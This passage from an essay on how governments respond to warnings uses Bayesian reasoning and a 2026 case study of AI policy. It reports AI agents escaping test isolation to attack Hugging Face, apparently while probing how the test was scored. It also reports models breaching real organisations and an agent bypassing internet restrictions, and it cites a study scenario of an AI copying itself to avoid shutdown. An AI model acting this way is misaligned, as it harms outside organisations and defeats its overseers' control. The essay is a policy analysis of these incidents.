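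This is a better argument than the one the critics attacked, but it relies less on the pandemic. If AI requires unprecedented competence, the outlook would be poor even if governments had handled COVID-19 as well as they handled the Year 2000 fault. Someone who believes moderately good regulation would be enough could accept everything Bensinger says about the pandemic and still be fairly hopeful. The argument is also less relevant to threats such as influenza, where an ordinary improvement in government could save many lives.

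### How far one failure should change an estimate

The claim that COVID-19 is only one case can be made more precise with Bayes' rule, which gives how much evidence should change a probability. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose we start with a 50% chance that governments are responsive, meaning that they generally respond well to warnings. After a pandemic like COVID-19, responsive governments would carry out major reforms 60% of the time, and unresponsive ones 20% of the time. The chance of seeing no major reform is therefore 40% if governments are responsive and 80% if they are not. If no major reform follows, the chance that they are responsive falls to 40 in 120, or about 33%, which is a substantial change but far from proof that they are unresponsive.

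Describing the outcome simply as "no major reform" hides the difference between some reform and none. Suppose the remaining probability divides as follows.

| What governments do after the pandemic | If responsive | If unresponsive | Chance that they are responsive, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major reform | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Partial reform | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| No reform | 10% | 40% | 20% |

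Counting the Pandemic Fund, the amended health regulations and the American restrictions as partial reform lowers the estimate only from 50% to 43%, while dismissing them as worthless lowers it to 20%. Much of the disagreement about what the pandemic showed may therefore be about how to classify the reforms.

The starting point also matters. With the simpler figures, someone who began at 80% would end at 67%, and someone who began at 10% would end at about 5%, so the two would still disagree after learning the same thing. It would take five independent failures of this strength to bring a person from 50% to below 5%. The pandemic failures were not independent, because the same governments faced the same virus and often copied one another. Counting each country or wave as a new case would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

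The lesson from the pandemic must then apply to a different threat, such as AI. Suppose that, because AI is a hard problem, even responsive governments would have only a 40% chance of handling a warning about it well, and unresponsive ones a 10% chance. If the chance that governments are responsive fell from 50% before the pandemic to 33% after it, the overall chance of handling the warning well would fall from 25% to 20%. On these figures, the difficulty of AI is a much larger reason for pessimism than the pandemic.

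People can also choose the inputs to suit the conclusion they want. The 60% and 20% should be the estimates someone would have given in 2019, but almost nobody wrote such numbers down, and it is hard to reconstruct them honestly now that we know what happened.

### Forecasts on record

In discussions during the pandemic, one participant expected public funding for pandemic prevention to rise a lot, while another saw a good chance that the new interest in prevention would fade within a few years of the pandemic's end, having achieved little. The second view was closer to what happened to health emergency funding, but neither participant gave a figure, so it is impossible to say how surprised either should have been.

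There are more numerical forecasts about AI, though few concern what governments will do. A prediction market from 2022 gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. In the same period, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, gave a 12% chance of an AI disaster at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the attacks of 11 September 2001. If such a disaster happened in 2023, he thought there was an 85% chance that it would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make the situation much worse, and only a 3% chance that it would make it much better. He stressed that these figures were unstable guesses.

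He thought that a warning could backfire because frightened governments might pass bad rules that are hard to undo, or restrict the most careful developers while reckless ones carried on elsewhere. Governments might also conclude that AI is so powerful that they need more of it. Sputnik supports this last concern, since the United States responded by competing harder.

Another forecaster multiplied four rough estimates to get about 0.66%. He gave a 75% chance of at least one warning about AI, a 50% chance that people working on AI risk would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then turn a catastrophic future into a good one. The last estimate mostly reflects how hard the problem is, and it lowers the total more than the other three combined. Doubling the chance of political influence would raise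 the result only to about 1.3%.

A small forecasting exercise asked experts about a different warning, in which AI systems take administrative control away from people. Its organisers suggested that the experts might expect no useful reaction to such a warning, or might think society would struggle to recover from it. Only four to six people answered each question, so the organisers advised against reading much into any single figure.

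*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that brought together people with opposing views of AI risk. The finding most likely to narrow their disagreement would be that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but this would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. If the same evidence carried equal weight for someone who began at 10%, their estimate would rise to about 53%. A warning may therefore alarm one minister but not another, even if both reason correctly.

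The same post counts a warning as convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. A convincing warning therefore moves policymakers by definition, which doesn't help us predict whether a real event would. The definition is also very strict, because a government could require safety tests or restrict chip sales without wanting development to stop.

Several of these writers have become more interested in what people do before a warning comes. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of its author, whose view changed immediately in response to ChatGPT, but only after years of thinking about what such a machine would mean. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that public but survivable AI failures now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, and that almost nobody is working out how to use them. Birkland's research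 on disasters similarly finds that reform depends partly on whether organised groups have a proposal ready. Such groups could also write down, before the next warning, which law they expect a particular government to pass and by what date.

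## Observation of a current case: artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026

Nobody yet knows how governments will deal with artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026, the public learned that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into computer systems outside the companies testing them. By early December, the United States had a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, a new task force and several draft laws, but still no comprehensive federal law on AI.

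### Who recognises the danger

Governments had named AI as a danger well before July. The American act of 2022 covers threats from emerging technologies, and RAND's 2024 assessment included AI among its six threats. In February 2026, about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the backing of some 30 countries. They judged that existing AI systems were not capable of operating outside anyone's control but were improving in relevant ways, and they noted that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

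Company heads have been blunter. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). These statements need some caution, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. But academics have said similar things; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, for example, compared trying to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) to Russian roulette.

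President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports, but his administration has acted on part of the danger. In June 2026, he ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining new models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the order as a reaction to cybersecurity risks. The American government therefore accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous if hackers use it, while its president rejects the larger claim that people could lose control of it. As with coronaviruses in Britain, whether officials recognised the threat depends on how broadly one describes it.

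Many specialists are also more hopeful than the public. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2025), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Someone can expect good effects overall and still fear a small chance of catastrophe, so these results don't show that most experts dismiss the danger.

### What Americans want and what they predict

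Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and they wanted it before the July incidents. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In October, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the US government should do more to regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves. Nearly seven in ten preferred the government. Some people don't want to choose between the two, and one Republican told the newspaper that both should be accountable. Shared responsibility was the most popular answer in a September poll that offered it as an option, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

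Predictions are more pessimistic. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. About 67% had little or none, up from 62% in 2024. Of all the questions in these polls, this one is the closest to asking for a forecast, but it combines two predictions. Respondents with little confidence may doubt that the government will act at all, or they may expect it to pass clumsy rules.

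Confidence also depends on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. In 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. The reversal may have come quickly, since The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Much of what people say about "the government" is therefore probably a judgement of the current administration. But most supporters of both parties were doubtful in both years. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

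Americans were more hopeful about the next pandemic than about AI. If the government does little about AI, the response gap will be wide relative to what people think it should do (normative expectations) but small relative to what they think it will do (predictive expectations).

The polls show no sign of a surge in alarm after the incidents, though the comparison is rough. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after two months of news about rogue agents, 64% gave that answer in the poll that Labow describes. However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and excluding them raises the February figure to 75%, which would make September look like a fall. Differences between the two panels could account for a change in either direction.

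It is less clear what people want the government to do. About eight in ten adults in the September poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But most people in the CBS poll wanted to slow AI down and also develop it faster than China does, which is possible only if China slows down too. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A law against unauthorised intrusions would satisfy more of these people than a ban on superintelligence.

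### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking abilities. The test should have kept the agents isolated, but they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and found that nearly 700 agents had taken part, as the news agency AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

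On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest breach more than three months after it happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

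Later that month, OpenAI reported that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. It also said that on 20 September an agent in training had bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

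These incidents were clearer warning shots about AI than COVID-19 was about laboratory safety, because the companies admitted what their systems had done. They were also much less frightening, since nobody died. They remain open to interpretation. An engineer may see a badly configured test, while someone worried about losing control of AI may give more weight to the fact that hundreds of agents pursued an aim nobody had given them.

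By October 2026, the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 incidents worldwide that year, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That total covers many kinds of harm and near misses, so it is a poor measure of how often AI agents escape from tests. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure that frequency reliably while disclosure is mostly voluntary.

### What governments did, and when

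Several of the measures people might credit to the incidents were already in progress before July.

| Date | Action | Legal force | Under way before July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Binding | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, with similar duties from January 2027 | Binding, but not yet in force | Yes |
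| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a system for assessing new models before release | Voluntary for companies | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models | Binding | Yes, under a 2024 law |
| August 2026 | The White House completes its framework for testing models | Voluntary and unpublished | Yes |
| 25 September 2026 | The US announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China | No binding limits on AI | Unclear |
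| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| 30 September 2026 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies | Enforces existing law | Reportedly |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | Coordinates agencies and writes a report | No |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in other countries | Binding | Unclear |
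| 3 December 2026 | The accord's signatories accept dates for audits and controls | Voluntary | No |

California is still deciding how to apply its law, a year after passing it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to matter well beyond the state. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists Illinois's law on AI in recruitment alongside laws in Colorado, Texas and other states, though recruitment has little to do with catastrophe. European regulators can act against American companies that sell in Europe and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

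The June order, issued almost six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, created a voluntary review in which companies give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before releasing it. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called this a sharp change of direction. But the order gave the government no authority to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

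The accord of 29 September also relies on its signatories' consent. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but only to "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

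Voluntary commitments can still acquire legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that they may shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. The testing system may also be less voluntary than it looks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it "de facto" licensing, meaning that companies in practice need approval to release a model. If that is right, classifying the administration's actions by legal force understates what it has done. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House has not published the framework it completed in August, so outsiders cannot easily check Conner's claim or tell which models the framework covers.

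Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were available by December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities.

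### The case for restraint and the case for binding rules

Opponents of new federal rules focus on what the country could lose. Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. On this view, slowing American companies would not slow AI itself, because Chinese developers would carry on and might take the lead. Opponents therefore see the harm from regulation as certain and the harm it is supposed to prevent as still conjectural.

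Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warns that large companies may use fears about safety to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, since a firm with thousands of lawyers can comply more easily than a start-up. He would rather enforce existing laws strictly against bad conduct. The commission's investigation follows that approach and can compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

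Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary promises fail when they matter most. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology executives have shown they cannot police themselves. Nat Purser, of an institute that campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, because their behaviour is harder to understand. The broken pledges in the Magdeburg experiment support part of this case, because a company that keeps a promise to pause may lose customers to one that carries on, while a law would bind both, at least within one country.

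Some campaigners want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all development of the most advanced models. Its director says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

The argument about China is strongest against a ban or a long pause, which could give a rival the lead. It is much weaker against compulsory audits or incident reports, which take a large company little time. The objection that the harm is unproven is also weaker against reporting rules. Nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe, but companies have admitted that their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and that is enough to justify requiring them to report such cases. Ferguson's worry that regulation would protect large companies from competition is a good reason to exempt small developers, as California's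 law largely does.

Whether to give officials the power to block a model is a harder question. They could refuse a safe model, denying people benefits that few would ever know they had missed, or approve a dangerous one that could do irreversible damage. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will worry more about the first error, so this part of the dispute depends on how likely catastrophe is, which experts disagree about.

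### Testing the two predictions

Soares expected warnings about AI to change little, whereas the idea of sleepwalk bias implies that people will work harder to avoid disaster than forecasters assume. By early December, the attack on Hugging Face had been public for less than five months.

The federal government reached an accord with the companies 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and set up a task force the following week. In mid-October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The new American measures that plausibly resulted from the incidents were all voluntary or advisory, and the binding laws in California, New York and Europe came from earlier decisions. A forecast in July that the US government would do nothing would have been wrong, as would a forecast that it would pass a safety law by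 the end of November.

Some measures could be mistaken for responses to the incidents. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, although Baker Botts describes federal enforcement as intensifying after the breaches. The November rule on chips concerns Chinese access to computing power, and the hearings on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, followed a scandal over its dealings with China. The idea of a compulsory framework for advanced models also predates July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June.

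If the incidents affected legislation, the effect is most likely in the content of the later bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting one of the leading proposals that month so that it would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The incidents gave her obvious reasons to do so, but the Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress, which reduced her need for Republican support in committee. The incidents and the election came within four months of each other, and there is no comparison case in which only one of them happened, so their effects are hard to separate.

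The election is ambiguous evidence that voters want AI safety. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their use of water and electricity. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Some of the 56% may have wanted to stop a building project without caring whether an auditor inspects OpenAI.

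Passing a law will still be difficult. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House to override him. The SAFE AI Act would give officials emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028.

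A few months without a law is also weak evidence that warnings don't work. The Montreal Protocol and the oil pollution law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill both took longer. Suppose responsive governments would pass a binding national law within five months of a warning 10% of the time, and unresponsive ones 2% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that governments are responsive should lower that only to about 48% after five months without a law.

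Several upcoming events will provide better evidence. The signatories' deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, and New York's law takes effect the next day. The task force's 120-day report is due in February 2027. If the companies miss their deadlines without consequences and the bills stall again in committee, Soares's prediction will look stronger. A binding law with money to enforce it would be strong evidence against it. The most likely results may be harder to interpret, because a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on time without publishing any of the auditor's findings.
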